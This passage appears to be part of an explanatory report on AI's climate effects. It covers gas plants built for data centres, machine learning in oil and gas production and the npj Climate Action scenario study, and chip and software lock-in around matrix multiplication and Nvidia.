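None of the three estimates is a forecast of what companies will build. Under Bloomberg's assumptions, emissions work out to about 2.5 Mt a year per gigawatt. If 38–47 GW of the planned capacity starts operating, as Thomas's percentages imply, it would emit roughly 95–120 Mt a year, or 6–8% of the American power industry's 2025 emissions. The IEA's 15–27 GW would emit about 38–68 Mt a year.

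### When the data centre leaves

The formula for committed emissions used for coal plants also works for a single gas plant. Suppose a developer builds 1 GW of combined-cycle capacity that runs at a capacity factor of 60% and emits 0.37 tonnes per MWh. Its yearly emissions are

1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.6 × 0.37 = 1.9 Mt.

Over 30 years, that comes to 58 Mt. A simple-cycle plant with the same output would emit about 94 Mt, at the rate Bird and colleagues use for such turbines.

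If the data centre leaves after 10 years, the plant will have emitted about 19 Mt. Whether it emits the other 39 Mt depends on who buys its power next.

The risk arises because the parts of the project have different lifespans. A company may replace its AI chips after about five years, since newer ones do more work with the same electricity. A power contract might last 10 to 20 years, and the plant 30 or more. The developer has good reason to accept this mismatch if the data centre earns back the cost of the plant within a year or two.

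A building with cooling equipment and a working power supply is valuable, so its owner may install the next generation of chips and keep the plant running. In that case, all 58 Mt may come from data centres. The plant could lose its data-centre customer if AI companies need fewer sites than they expected, or if this one is too remote or outdated to attract another tenant.

The plant might sell its power to the grid. Like an old coal plant, it would then compete on its running cost alone. If that cost is $45 per MWh and power from a new clean plant costs $60 per MWh, a carbon price of about $41 a tonne would make the two equal.

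The effect on the climate would also depend on what the gas plant displaced. If it replaced a coal plant that emits one tonne per MWh, each MWh would cut emissions by 0.63 tonnes. If it were built instead of a wind farm, each MWh would add 0.37 tonnes.

The other possibility is that nobody wants the power and the plant becomes a stranded asset. This is more likely for a plant with no grid connection, because it cannot supply other customers until somebody builds a line. Its owner may still be able to sell the turbines or engines for use at another site, where they would continue to burn gas.

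Data centres could raise American gas demand by up to six billion cubic feet a day by 2030, according to a 2024 S&P estimate cited by Bird and colleagues. New pipelines to meet that demand could extend the commitment to gas beyond any one plant, and increasing returns could then strengthen what began as a sunk cost. Once a pipeline reaches an area, the next gas plant there is cheaper to supply, and the pipeline's owner has a reason to look for new customers when a data centre leaves.

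### Who pays for a stranded plant

Suppose the plant cost $2 billion and its owner planned to recover the money evenly over 30 years. Ignoring interest, $1.33 billion would still be outstanding after 10 years. If private investors own the plant, they lose that money unless their contract requires the data centre to pay it. In west Texas, for example, the oil company Chevron is building a gas plant to power a Microsoft data centre, and their contract would largely determine how the two companies split such a loss.

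If a utility built the plant, regulators may let it recover the money from its remaining customers. For a utility with two million customers, that would be about $670 each. Private ownership shifts this risk from households to investors, which is the best argument for asking data centre companies to provide their own power. Investors then have a reason to demand a long contract or a high price before they build.

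But households can still pay indirectly. Clean Energy Group (2026) notes a concern that plants for data centres will compete with other users for natural gas and raise its price. Bird and colleagues expect competition for turbines to also raise costs. These costs arise while the data centre operates, whether or not it later leaves.

### Alternatives to round-the-clock gas

The simplest way to avoid the commitment is to cancel the plant. A cancelled gas plant emits nothing, and the developer loses little money if it cancels before ordering turbines. Developers withdrew more than 750 GW of proposed power plants from grid connection queues in 2025, according to Rives and Dlin. In July 2026 a company abandoned its part of a 2,100-acre data centre development in Virginia after local protests and lawsuits.

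Technology companies are also among the largest buyers of clean power. They signed 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable electricity in 2025, according to Development Docket's *Data Center Electricity Demand Surged 17% in 2025, Will Double by 2030* (2026), a summary of IEA findings. These contracts help developers finance wind and solar farms. But a company can buy as much clean power in a year as it uses and still not run on clean power, because the power it buys may be generated at a different time or place from where it uses electricity.

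A data centre's yearly accounts can show 100% clean electricity even if a gas plant supplies it every night. For example, a 1 GW data centre uses 24 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a day. Suppose a solar farm produces the same amount, all within ten hours of daylight. The data centre can use at most 10 GWh as the farm produces it. The other 14 GWh goes to the grid, and the data centre needs the same amount from elsewhere after dark.

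Batteries could close the gap, but they would have to be large. Huang and colleagues mention one that Meta is installing beside a solar farm in New Mexico, which can deliver 50 megawatts for four hours, or 0.2 GWh. Storing 14 GWh would take 70 such batteries, and more for cloudy days. A smaller battery could still reduce gas use. If it and solar panels supply 70% of the data centre's power, an on-site gas plant burns 70% less fuel. Amazon is considering solar power and batteries at its west Texas site.

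Battery projects are also growing quickly. The IEA reports that one data centre operator has agreed to a battery project with four times the energy capacity of the previous record. The agency expects data centres to have 20–25 GW of batteries by 2030, partly to smooth the power use of AI computers, which can change by more than half within a second.

Nuclear and geothermal plants can supply clean power day and night. Conditional agreements between data centre operators and developers of small nuclear reactors grew from 25 GW to 45 GW in about a year, according to Development Docket. In 2024 Microsoft signed a 20-year contract for power from a Three Mile Island reactor that was due to restart, and Google has agreed to buy geothermal power in Nevada through the local utility.

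Most of the small reactors will arrive too late to be an alternative to the gas plants that developers want this decade. Some developers may build gas plants to supply power until reactors are ready, but this could make the later switch harder. A new reactor would replace a finished gas plant only if its power cost less than running the gas plant, a rule required the switch, or the data centre company were willing to pay more to meet its climate goals. Amazon and Microsoft say their climate goals have not changed.

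Data centres can also reduce the need for new plants by drawing less power from the grid when demand is highest. Suppose a region's existing plants could supply a new 1 GW data centre for all but 100 hours of the year. Running the data centre on full grid power during those hours would require another gigawatt of generating capacity. If it switched off or used its own supply instead, the region would not need the extra capacity. Switching off completely would cost the data centre in the earlier example about $57 million a year in lost earnings, which is small compared with what it would earn by connecting to the grid three years sooner.

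Some kinds of computing are more flexible than others. Huang and colleagues explain that training a model takes steady, high power but includes pauses when the computers save their progress, so an operator may be able to stop and restart it. Users mostly send questions during the working day, when other electricity demand is often high too. An operator could move some of that work to another region or power it with its own generators. Running the 1 GW gas plant for only 100 hours a year would emit about 37,000 tonnes, or 2% of what it emits at a capacity factor of 60%. The grid would supply the remaining power, which would also cause emissions.

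### Tariffs, pauses and pledges

Several US states now make large new customers share the financial risk of building power infrastructure for them. In 2025 Ohio's regulators approved a tariff that requires data centres connecting to the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they request for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Connection requests to the utility then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW, which suggests that many had been speculative. Virginia has approved 14-year contracts with minimum payments for Dominion Energy's largest new customers, starting in 2027.

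A 12-year minimum term covers only part of a plant's cost. In the example of the $2 billion plant, a data centre that leaves after 10 years would owe about $133 million for the last two years of its contract, and others would have to pay the remaining $1.2 billion. To remove that risk, the tariff would have to recover the full cost within 12 years, at $167 million a year instead of $67 million, which a data centre earning $5 billion could easily afford.

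Paying off a gas plant faster protects households, but it does not by itself stop the plant from continuing to burn gas, because the plant still costs the same to run. Faster repayment reduces emissions mainly when a customer who would have to pay for the plant decides not to request it. It may also make the plant easier to close, because the utility stops earning a return on it sooner.

Texas has tried to make demand more flexible as well. A 2025 law allows the grid operator to require large new data centres to cut their electricity use in an emergency. The IEA recommends connecting data centres sooner if they agree that the grid need not always supply their full demand.

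Local opposition has led to more direct limits. A poll cited by Semafor's *Data center demand drives gas development surge* (2026) found that 75% of American voters oppose new data centres in their area. On 14 July 2026 New York became the first state to halt construction of large data centres, for up to one year. By then lawmakers in 14 other states had considered bills to ban or delay them, but six of the bills had failed and Maine's governor had vetoed another. Some towns and counties, including Monterey Park in California, have introduced their own bans.

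Texas governor Greg Abbott announced a pause in data centre approvals in the summer of 2026. That could affect gas plants far more than New York's halt, since 32 of the 74 on-site plants that Bird and colleagues counted would be in Texas. Ohio, which has 10 of them, stopped considering new requests for its data centre tax exemption in May. A pause may only delay a project or send it to another state, but a delay can still matter if cleaner sources or grid connections become available in the meantime.

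These rules can also work against one another. Utility tariffs apply only to customers who use the grid, so a developer can avoid them by building an off-grid gas plant. The federal pledge also encourages off-grid plants, without requiring them to be clean. At the UN climate talks in November 2026, negotiators launched another voluntary pledge for companies and countries to power data centres with clean energy and disclose more about their emissions.

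A permit could address the commitment more directly by allowing an on-site plant to run full-time only until the data centre gets a grid connection. If the connection took five years and the 1 GW plant then ran as a backup for 100 hours a year, it would emit about 11 Mt over 30 years instead of 58 Mt. The data centre's total emissions would depend on how clean the grid had become, but the gas plant would no longer need a new customer when the data centre left.

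## Machine learning in oil and gas production

The gas plant that Chevron is building for a Microsoft data centre in Texas may also help Chevron produce more oil and gas. A Chevron executive told analysts in June 2026 that the company would use some of the resulting computing power for its own AI, according to Wired's *AI could help fossil fuel companies create more emissions*. Enabled emissions are those that occur because a tool, such as machine learning, made fossil fuel production cheaper or larger. Researchers estimated in August 2026 that enabled emissions could be several times larger than those from data centres.

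### What the programs do

Oil companies search for deposits by sending sound waves into the ground and recording the echoes from layers of rock. Turning the recordings into a three-dimensional picture used to take a year. The consultancy BCG says AI can cut that to about two weeks, according to Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution*. *AI Was Supposed to Cut Emissions* (Hofmann, 2026) reports that the Norwegian company Equinor also reprocessed old recordings from Norway's continental shelf and made 27 discoveries with the sharper images. Equinor credited new seismic technology as well as AI, so it is unclear how many discoveries it would have missed without AI.

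According to S&P Global, programs can adjust the speed of the drill bit and the mix of drilling fluid during drilling, often automatically. In a working field, they adjust the pumps, control the water that operators inject to push oil towards the wells, and warn of equipment failures. McKinsey's *Can upstream oil and gas produce value* says these tasks suit AI because the equipment produces constant measurements and the effect of a change shows up at once. *The Hidden AI Carbon Emissions That Aren't Being Counted* (Scotten, 2026) cites Devon Energy, an American producer that reported a 25% improvement in production after it began monitoring its rigs with machine learning.

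The largest claims are about old fields. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie used an AI tool to compare the world's significant oil fields with similar ones, and concluded that better recovery could yield from 470 billion to more than 1 trillion extra barrels. Beer (2025), in *A trillion more barrels of oil*, quotes the analyst Ketan Joshi's calculation that a trillion barrels would release about 430 Gt of carbon dioxide.

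That total is a poor measure of AI's effect, because the program only identified fields that produce less than they could, and companies would extract the extra oil with established methods. A Wood Mackenzie spokesperson also conceded that much of it would not be profitable in current conditions. But old fields still matter more than new discoveries. Oilfield Technology reports that since the 1980s the industry has met growing demand mainly by raising its estimates of what existing fields can produce.

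### From lower costs to higher emissions

An oil field's output declines with age, but many of its running costs do not. The construction cost is sunk, as with an old coal plant, so the owner keeps the field open until sales no longer cover the running costs. Suppose a platform costs $200 million a year to run and oil sells for $60 a barrel. The platform breaks even at about 3.3 million barrels a year. If machine learning cuts the running cost by 10%, the break-even output drops to 3 million barrels. With output falling by 8% a year, the field stays open about 15 months longer and produces another 4 million barrels.

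Savings across many fields also lower the price of oil. Suppose the world uses 100 million barrels a day at $70 each, AI cuts the cost of producing every barrel by $7, and a 1% change in price changes both consumption and production by 0.3%. Competition then lowers the price by half the saving, $3.50 or 5%. People use 1.5% more oil because they drive and fly more and fewer of them switch to electricity. At Joshi's figure of 0.43 tonnes per barrel, the extra oil emits about 235 Mt of carbon dioxide a year.

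On the same assumptions, when one company produces more oil, global emissions rise by less than the amount released by burning that oil. In 2019 Microsoft and ExxonMobil announced a partnership that they said could raise Exxon's output by as much as 50,000 barrels a day (Atkin, 2026, *AI’s climate problem is worse than we thought*). Burning that much oil emits nearly 8 Mt a year. But the added supply would lower the price slightly, and other producers would pump less. World consumption would rise by 25,000 barrels a day, and emissions by nearly 4 Mt a year.

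Bloomberg's *AI Expected to Dampen Oil Prices Over Next Decade, Goldman Says* (2024) reports that Goldman Sachs expected AI to cut the cost of American shale oil by 30% within a decade and to delay the peak in its production. Higher supply could lower the oil price by $5 a barrel, while the demand that AI creates could raise it by $2. The net fall of $3 understates the effect on emissions, because cheaper supply and stronger demand both increase the amount of oil people burn.

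### A study of 64 scenarios

Will Alpine, Nathan Geldner, Holly Alpine and Maksym Chepeliev (2026) estimated the global effect in *AI's fossil fuel applications enable more emissions than its renewables applications avoid* (*npj Climate Action*). They used a general equilibrium model, which represents the world's industries and consumers with linked equations and finds the prices at which supply matches demand in every market. If gas becomes cheaper to produce, for example, the model calculates how much more of it power companies buy, how much less they spend on wind and coal, and where investors move their money.

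The researchers represented AI as a set of "productivity shocks", each of which lets an industry produce more from the same labour and equipment. Inside Climate News explains that they based these on data and forecasts for both fossil fuels and renewables, assumed levels of AI use from none to heavy, and adjusted the results to match the IEA's projections for 2035. The 64 scenarios varied the gains in fossil fuels, renewables and other parts of the energy system. *Artificial intelligence may accelerate oil extraction, but also increase emissions* gives the main results:

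| Case | Change in yearly carbon dioxide emissions |
|---|---|
| Gains in fossil fuels only | +0.6 to +2.4 Gt |
| Fossil fuels and renewables adopt AI at about the same pace | +0.47 to +1.8 Gt |
| AI's net effect with a carbon price of $80 a tonne | about +0.7 Gt |
| AI's net effect with a carbon price of $308 a tonne | about +0.1 Gt |

The increase of 0.47 to 1.8 Gt equals 1.2–4.8% of the world's energy-related emissions in 2024. Gains in renewables offset only about a quarter of the increase from fossil fuels. To offset all of it, renewable productivity would have to rise by 4–5% for every 1% rise in fossil fuel productivity. Holly Alpine told Axios that emissions fell only in scenarios where AI brought no gain in fossil fuel productivity (*AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions*, 2026).

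The main reason is probably that fossil fuels supply more than four times as much energy as all other sources together, so an equal percentage gain has a far larger effect. The gain that renewables need to break even should therefore shrink as they grow. A second reason, Scotten reports, is that permits and fragmented regulation hold back many renewable projects, and AI does little about either. An oil company, by contrast, can apply a new program to a field that already has wells and pipelines.

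The net increase is about 2.6 to 10 times the current emissions of data centres. Several news reports give a range of 3.3 to 13.3 times, which counts only the gains in fossil fuels.

### How reliable the estimate is

The method almost guarantees the direction of the result, because in a model where AI makes fossil fuels cheaper to produce, people will normally burn more of them. The study adds an estimate of how much more, which depends on the productivity gains the researchers assumed.

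The number of scenarios adds less support than it seems to, because their agreement partly reflects the range of gains that the researchers chose. Emissions never fell while fossil fuel productivity was rising, so if a large enough gain in renewables would cancel the increase, none of the scenarios can have included a renewable gain much more than four or five times the fossil one.

The gains for fossil fuels came from oil and gas companies' own reports, according to Wired. Companies like to tell investors about their successes and seldom publicise failures. Goldman's forecast has a similar weakness. It assumed a 25% productivity gain seen in early users of AI, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI likely to weigh on oil prices over the next decade* (2024), and early users may be the companies with the most to gain. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate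 solutions* reports that an IEA survey found energy companies were adopting AI slowly because they lacked skills and their data was scattered.

AI's effect is also hard to separate from that of earlier technology. Greenberg's *AI Net Climate Impact Could Be More Negative Than We Thought* cites an IEA estimate that AI could increase the world's recoverable oil and gas by 5%. Years earlier, according to UGCenter, the IEA had given the same figure for digital technology in general, including sensors and better seismic processing. Goldman's analysts called AI a mere continuation of decades of productivity improvements. If the IEA projections behind the study already include such improvements, the study counts part of the gain twice.

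The estimate could also be too low, because AI has improved quickly and the gains that companies had reported by 2026 came from older systems. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *AI could unlock $230 billion in annual upstream oil and gas value*, McKinsey estimates that current technology could be worth $65 billion a year to oil and gas producers in the near term, out of a full potential of $230 billion. McKinsey advises companies on such projects, so it too has a reason to be optimistic.

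A carbon price of $308 a tonne reduces AI's modelled contribution to about 0.1 Gt, compared with up to 1.8 Gt without one. Few governments charge anything close to $308, so the range without a carbon price describes what is likely under weak climate policy. The model leaves out methane, data centres and any breakthrough AI might bring in fusion or long-term energy storage. The OECD's *AI Use in Fossil Fuel Sector Drives Net Increase in Global Emissions* (2026) classifies the matter as a hazard, meaning a plausible future harm, because the evidence consists of modelled scenarios.

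Two of the four researchers, the married couple Will and Holly Alpine, are also campaigners. They left Microsoft in 2024 over its work for oil companies and founded the Enabled Emissions Campaign. According to Atkin, they began campaigning before they knew how large the problem was and started the study to find out. Their commitment could have influenced which gains they considered realistic and which figures they emphasised, such as the comparison with data centres that leaves out renewables, but it does not make the model wrong. Chepeliev is an economist at Purdue University who works on the underlying model, and the journal had the paper peer-reviewed. Jon Koomey, an energy researcher who was not involved in the study, told Wired that the conclusions seemed solid, although nobody yet knows the net effect for sure.

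### Finding methane leaks

Machine learning has already helped to cut methane emissions from oil and gas. Methane, the main component of natural gas, often leaks from wells and pipelines, and over 20 years it warms the climate about 80 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. The UN Environment Programme runs a system that searches data from more than 30 satellite instruments for large leaks and alerts the companies and governments responsible. UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026) reports that AI lets the programme's analysts process 12 to 15 times as much data. AI found 80–85% of the confirmed leaks before an expert looked at them, and experts check every detection before the UN sends an alert.

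Since 2024 the system has contributed to more than 40 actions to reduce leaks, at sources that had emitted an estimated 1.2 Mt of methane. Over 20 years, that much methane warms the climate about as much as 96 Mt of carbon dioxide, roughly a fifth of the low estimate in the npj Climate Action study. This is better evidence than a company's forecast because it concerns actual leaks, but the sources had already emitted the 1.2 Mt, and the saving depends on how long they would have continued to leak. Leaks also have to be repaired once they are found, and the UN is still urging countries to respond to 80% of its alerts.

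AI can also cut the energy that oil companies use to run pumps and drills. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade group, told Axios that its members are producing more energy while reducing emissions. That can be true of emissions from production, but most of the carbon dioxide from a barrel of oil comes from burning it. A government could require leak detection without encouraging more drilling, so the benefits of leak detection are not a strong argument for the other uses of AI in oil fields.

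### Savings elsewhere in the economy

Electricity grids offer some of the clearest savings. A power line can safely carry more current in cold or windy weather, which cools it. *Energy and AI* (IEA, 2025) reports that lines can typically carry 20–30% above their fixed limit for about 90% of the year. AI can help operators decide when to use this capacity instead of turning wind farms down. But only 23% of the grid operators the IEA surveyed in 13 countries used AI in real-time operations, because mistakes there can cause blackouts.

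In power stations, the same tools could save fuel or prolong lock-in. The IEA estimates that AI could help coal and gas plants produce 6–8% more electricity from each unit of fuel, avoiding 850 Mt of carbon dioxide. Better maintenance could also keep plants open four years longer, which would delay the retirement of 170 GW of coal plants and 60 GW of gas plants by 2035. The IEA suggests that this might avoid locking in new plants for decades. That would help if the owner would otherwise have built another coal plant, but it would prolong the use of fossil fuels if they would have built a wind farm.

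Other researchers have estimated much larger savings across the economy. *Green and intelligent* (2025), a study by the Grantham Research Institute and the consultancy Systemiq, covers power, food and transport. It found that AI could cut emissions by the equivalent of 3.2–5.4 Gt of carbon dioxide a year by 2035, according to LSE's *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually*. Scientific American reports that data centres would add 0.4–1.6 Gt. Allianz's *Code, carbon, kilowatts*, drawing on the IEA, puts the saving at about 1.4 Gt, or 0.75 Gt after subtracting the emissions of AI's own infrastructure.

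These estimates describe what AI could do if people applied it well, while the npj Climate Action study asks what markets would do with cheaper production. Subtracting the study's 0.6–2.4 Gt for fossil fuels gives a rough idea of how they compare:

| Estimate of savings | Saving after data centres | Net effect after adding fossil fuel gains |
|---|---|---|
| *Green and intelligent* | 1.6 to 5.0 Gt | Between a cut of 4.4 Gt and a rise of 0.8 Gt |
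| IEA figures, from Allianz | 0.75 Gt | Between a cut of 0.15 Gt and a rise of 1.65 Gt |

The estimates use different methods, so these sums cannot settle the question, but they show that enabled emissions are large enough to change the answer. Faster economic growth could also change the answer. MIT Sloan reports a simulation in which AI makes the world economy 25% larger and, without new climate policy, raises expected warming in 2100 from 3.3°C to 3.6°C.

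The savings may also be harder to achieve than the gains in oil production. The energy analyst Amory Lovins told Beer that fierce competition makes oil companies more likely to use AI than companies in the many other industries where it could cut emissions. An oil company keeps the profit from an extra barrel, whereas a bus company that persuades drivers to take the bus is not paid for the pollution it prevents.

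### Proposals to restrict contracts

No national or international rules cover the oil and gas industry's use of AI, according to Scotten. Technology companies report emissions from their own operations and suppliers, but usually not from how customers use their products. Will Alpine wants more disclosure as a first step. Holly Alpine argues that governments should also directly limit AI-driven productivity gains in fossil fuels. Schön and colleagues propose a more general rule requiring developers to assess a large AI system's wider environmental risks before putting it into use, with independent checks on the results.

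Disclosure would need a common method. Microsoft could report the Exxon partnership as 8 Mt a year if it counted every extra barrel, or 4 Mt if it allowed for other producers cutting output. The second figure depends on assumptions about the world market. Reporting the number of barrels would be simpler and harder to manipulate.

A limit on contracts might apply only to custom tools that technology companies build for oil production. Public Citizen's *New Peer-Reviewed Study Finds that AI Boosts Fossil Fuels More than Renewables* stresses that oil companies buy such tools as well as using publicly available ones. The supplier knows what a custom tool is for, so a regulator could enforce the limit more easily than a ban on using general AI models. Roberts (2026) lists two voluntary precedents in *At least for now, AI is making climate change worse*: Google's decision in 2020 to drop future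 AI projects for oil extraction, and the rules Microsoft published in 2022 for its work with energy companies.

In response to the study, a Microsoft spokesperson told Inside Climate News that technology can help whole industries cut emissions, in a way that "balances today’s energy needs with the innovation required for tomorrow". The spokesperson did not address the company's oil contracts. Chevron told Wired that it had worked with Microsoft for years to use Microsoft's technology across its business. Brian Janous, a former colleague of Holly Alpine's who now develops data centres, welcomed the pressure on companies but doubted that it would change much. He expects clean technology to win anyway and would rather focus on using AI to help it.

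If one AI supplier withdrew, an oil company could turn to another. SLB, Halliburton and Baker Hughes, which provide drilling services around the world, already use AI to guide drills and place wells. A rule for all suppliers in one country would do more than a single company's promise to withdraw, but foreign suppliers and the oil companies' own programmers could still do the work. A binding limit on oil production would apply whoever wrote the software, so companies could not respond by selling more oil if AI made each barrel cheaper to produce.

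## Large models and the chips they run on

The data centres that developers want to power with gas contain chips that do one kind of arithmetic very fast, and nearly every large AI model depends on that arithmetic. Researchers may have settled on methods that need enormous amounts of computation mainly because suitable chips were available, which would make the demand for electricity partly an accident of history. It is also possible that no other methods work as well, and that the technology requires this much electricity.

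### Why graphics chips suit neural networks

Large models are neural networks, programs that turn an input such as a sentence into numbers and pass them through many layers. Each layer multiplies its numbers by stored values called weights and adds up the results, which is called matrix multiplication. A layer that takes in 1,000 numbers and produces 1,000 needs a million multiplications. To train the network, a computer compares its output with the right answer, adjusts all the weights slightly and repeats this over a vast number of examples.

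None of the million multiplications depends on the result of another, so they can all be done at the same time. An ordinary processor (CPU) has at most a few hundred cores, each designed to follow long and varied instructions. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of simpler units that do the same operation at once. Engineers designed it this way for video games, which need a colour for each of millions of pixels many times a second. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, graphics chips are also optimised for multiplying numbers and adding up the products, which is most of what a neural network does.

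### The hardware lottery

The computer scientist Hooker (2020) made the first full case that chips influence which methods succeed. Hooker calls it a "hardware lottery" when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is neural networks. By the end of the 1980s researchers had the essential parts, including the standard procedure for calculating how to adjust each weight. But they had only CPUs to run the networks on, and most of the field lost interest for about two decades. In 2012 one team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same with two CPU cores and four graphics chips.

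Neural networks now benefit from the "hardware lottery", in which methods succeed because they suit the available chips. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind describe in the blog Computer Architecture Today how chips favour certain methods, those methods come to dominate, and companies then build even more specialised chips for them. Software strengthens this loop, because any problem that a researcher can restate as matrix multiplication benefits at once from decades of work on speeding up that operation.

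Suppose two methods take equally long on an ordinary processor, but one spends 95% of its time on matrix multiplication and the other 50%. On a chip that does matrix multiplication 50 times faster and everything else at the same speed, the first method runs about 14 times faster and the second about twice as fast. A researcher comparing them on that chip would find the first about seven times faster and would probably drop the second. The chip's designers would then see little demand for anything but matrix multiplication.

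Hooker reports that capsule networks, a design for recognising images, ran acceptably on CPUs but poorly on specialised chips, because some of their steps did not suit those chips. Designing a new chip cost $30–80 million and took two to three years, according to Hooker. A researcher with an unusual idea might need a new chip to get good results, but could hardly raise the money without showing such results first.

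The opposing view is that matrix multiplication won on merit. The computer scientist Rich Sutton has argued that the methods that make best use of growing computing power eventually win, and neural networks use it extremely well. The essay *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023) also disputes Hooker's account. It attributes most of the differences between neural networks and the brain to their different hardware, since each has to use whatever operations its hardware does efficiently.

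That may explain why neural networks work so well on graphics chips, but it also implies that different chips would have favoured different methods. Nobody knows whether any of those methods would have needed less energy. Researchers could test the Dvorak keyboard against QWERTY, but the rival to neural networks may be a method still too undeveloped to test.

Hooker's example of neural networks shows that a field can escape lock-in. Neural networks escaped because the games industry had already paid for developing the chips they needed, much as phone makers paid for developing the batteries that electric cars later used.

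### What it costs to leave Nvidia

Depending on graphics chips in general is different from depending on Nvidia, which sells most of those used for AI. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a free system for programming its graphics chips to do general calculations. CUDA programs do not run directly on other makers' chips.

Most researchers write their programs in a framework such as PyTorch rather than in CUDA. The framework translates the programs for several makers' chips, so ordinary code is fairly easy to move. But the framework runs on top of routines that Nvidia's engineers have been tuning for almost twenty years, and large AI developers add their own. Engineers have to rewrite these for a new chip, check that the results still agree and find out why some are slow. They also lose familiar tools and the help of colleagues who have met the same faults before. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg describe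 the resulting deadlock for unusual hardware in general, which nobody uses because it lacks the support that more users would bring.

The following invented figures compare two companies that could rent a rival's chips for 30% less. Both would run the old and new chips side by side for three months.

| | Large AI developer | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending on Nvidia chips | $1 billion | $2 million |
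| Yearly saving | $300 million | $600,000 |
| Rewriting and testing software | $60 million | $1.5 million |
| Three months of the rival's chips during the changeover | $175 million | $350,000 |
| Time to recover the cost | 9 months | 3 years |

The large developer should switch, but the small company might hesitate because another chip could be cheaper in three years. Software quality matters even more than price. If the rival's chips did only 75% of the expected work because their software was less mature, the saving would be about 7% instead of 30%. The large developer would then need more than four years to recover the cost of switching, and the small company would need nearly 15.

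The largest buyers have found other suppliers. Google has designed its own AI chips, called TPUs, for over a decade. Its partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Those chips had as much combined computing power as 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, twice the previous quarter's figure. Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia.

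Chinese companies have a stronger reason to switch, because American export controls restrict their access to Nvidia's best chips, but the change has been slow. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei's chips has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

Nvidia's software seems to have a fairly weak hold on companies that spend billions and a much stronger one on everyone else. That hold may weaken further as AI models get better at translating code for other chips, since engineers can easily check whether the new code gives the same results and runs as fast. But Google's chips are even more specialised for matrix multiplication than Nvidia's. A company that switches to them still uses methods built on matrix multiplication, much as a driver who buys an electric car still depends on roads and parking.

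### Rival designs and smaller models

Most large language models use a design called the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. In its standard form, it compares each word of a text with every other word. A text of 1,000 words needs about a million comparisons, and one of 2,000 words needs four million, so processing long documents takes a lot of computation.

Researchers have developed several ways to reduce this work. State-space models keep a running summary of the text, so the work grows only in proportion to the text's length. Other models combine this design with the transformer. A "mixture of experts" divides part of a model into sections and uses only a few for each piece of text. All of these still consist largely of matrix multiplication, and their designers adapted them to existing chips. Their success therefore shows that the transformer can be replaced, but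 does not show that other chips could replace the existing ones.

An ordinary language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, while a text diffusion model starts with a garbled version of a whole passage and refines it over several rounds. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built for transformers could lead the field to neglect text diffusion even if it would be better in the long run. Google nevertheless demonstrated a fast text diffusion model in May 2025, so the shortage of suitable hardware has not stopped work on the approach.

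Small models are better evidence that AI can work with less computation. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best freely available models that could run on a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the best models overall. Someone satisfied with last year's quality may therefore not need a data centre. But developers often train small models on the output of large ones, so a good small model may still depend on someone first training a large one.

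### The falling cost of a given result

The cost of using machine learning for a task of fixed difficulty has fallen extremely fast, which suggests that the field is not locked into ever greater computation. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that the cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

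The cost of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. The price of computing fell only about a sixth as fast, so cheaper chips cannot explain most of the change. Better methods and competition probably explain most of it, although prices may also be low because AI companies are selling at a loss.

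Other researchers have found a smaller fall in prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts it at 5- to 10-fold a year. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tracked posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers and adjusted them for quality. The resulting index fell by 0.73 log points a year, which means prices roughly halved each year. Leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data changes that result by 0.49 log points, so the figure is far from exact.

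Part of the gap probably arises because Roodman and Bye chose the cheapest model for each score, whereas many customers buy a more expensive one. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer models reason at length and produce far more text for each answer. The two results are compatible because an answer of last year's quality now costs much less, but many buyers spend the saving on a better one.

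The companies' own records also suggest that the path is flexible. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the recent growth in models' abilities had come mainly from better methods rather than more computation. Most of Anthropic's Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, roughly what 20,000 H100 chips can do in five months at 40% of their rated speed. Outsiders' estimates of the computation used had usually been too high.

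This is good evidence against the idea that models can improve only by growing. It is much weaker evidence against lock-in to the present kind of method, because nearly all the progress has been in neural networks that run on matrix-multiplication chips. Research on petrol engines similarly made cars more efficient and petrol harder to displace. If costs fall 13-fold a year, a rival method that takes two years to develop must be about 170 times cheaper than today's methods to match them by then, or about four times cheaper on Zhu's figures.

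Kaplan also calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find and test better methods. Even as methods improved, Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, by Epoch AI's estimate.

### More use at lower cost

Growth in use can outweigh gains in efficiency. If the energy per task falls tenfold but people ask for 15 times as many tasks, total energy use rises by 50%.

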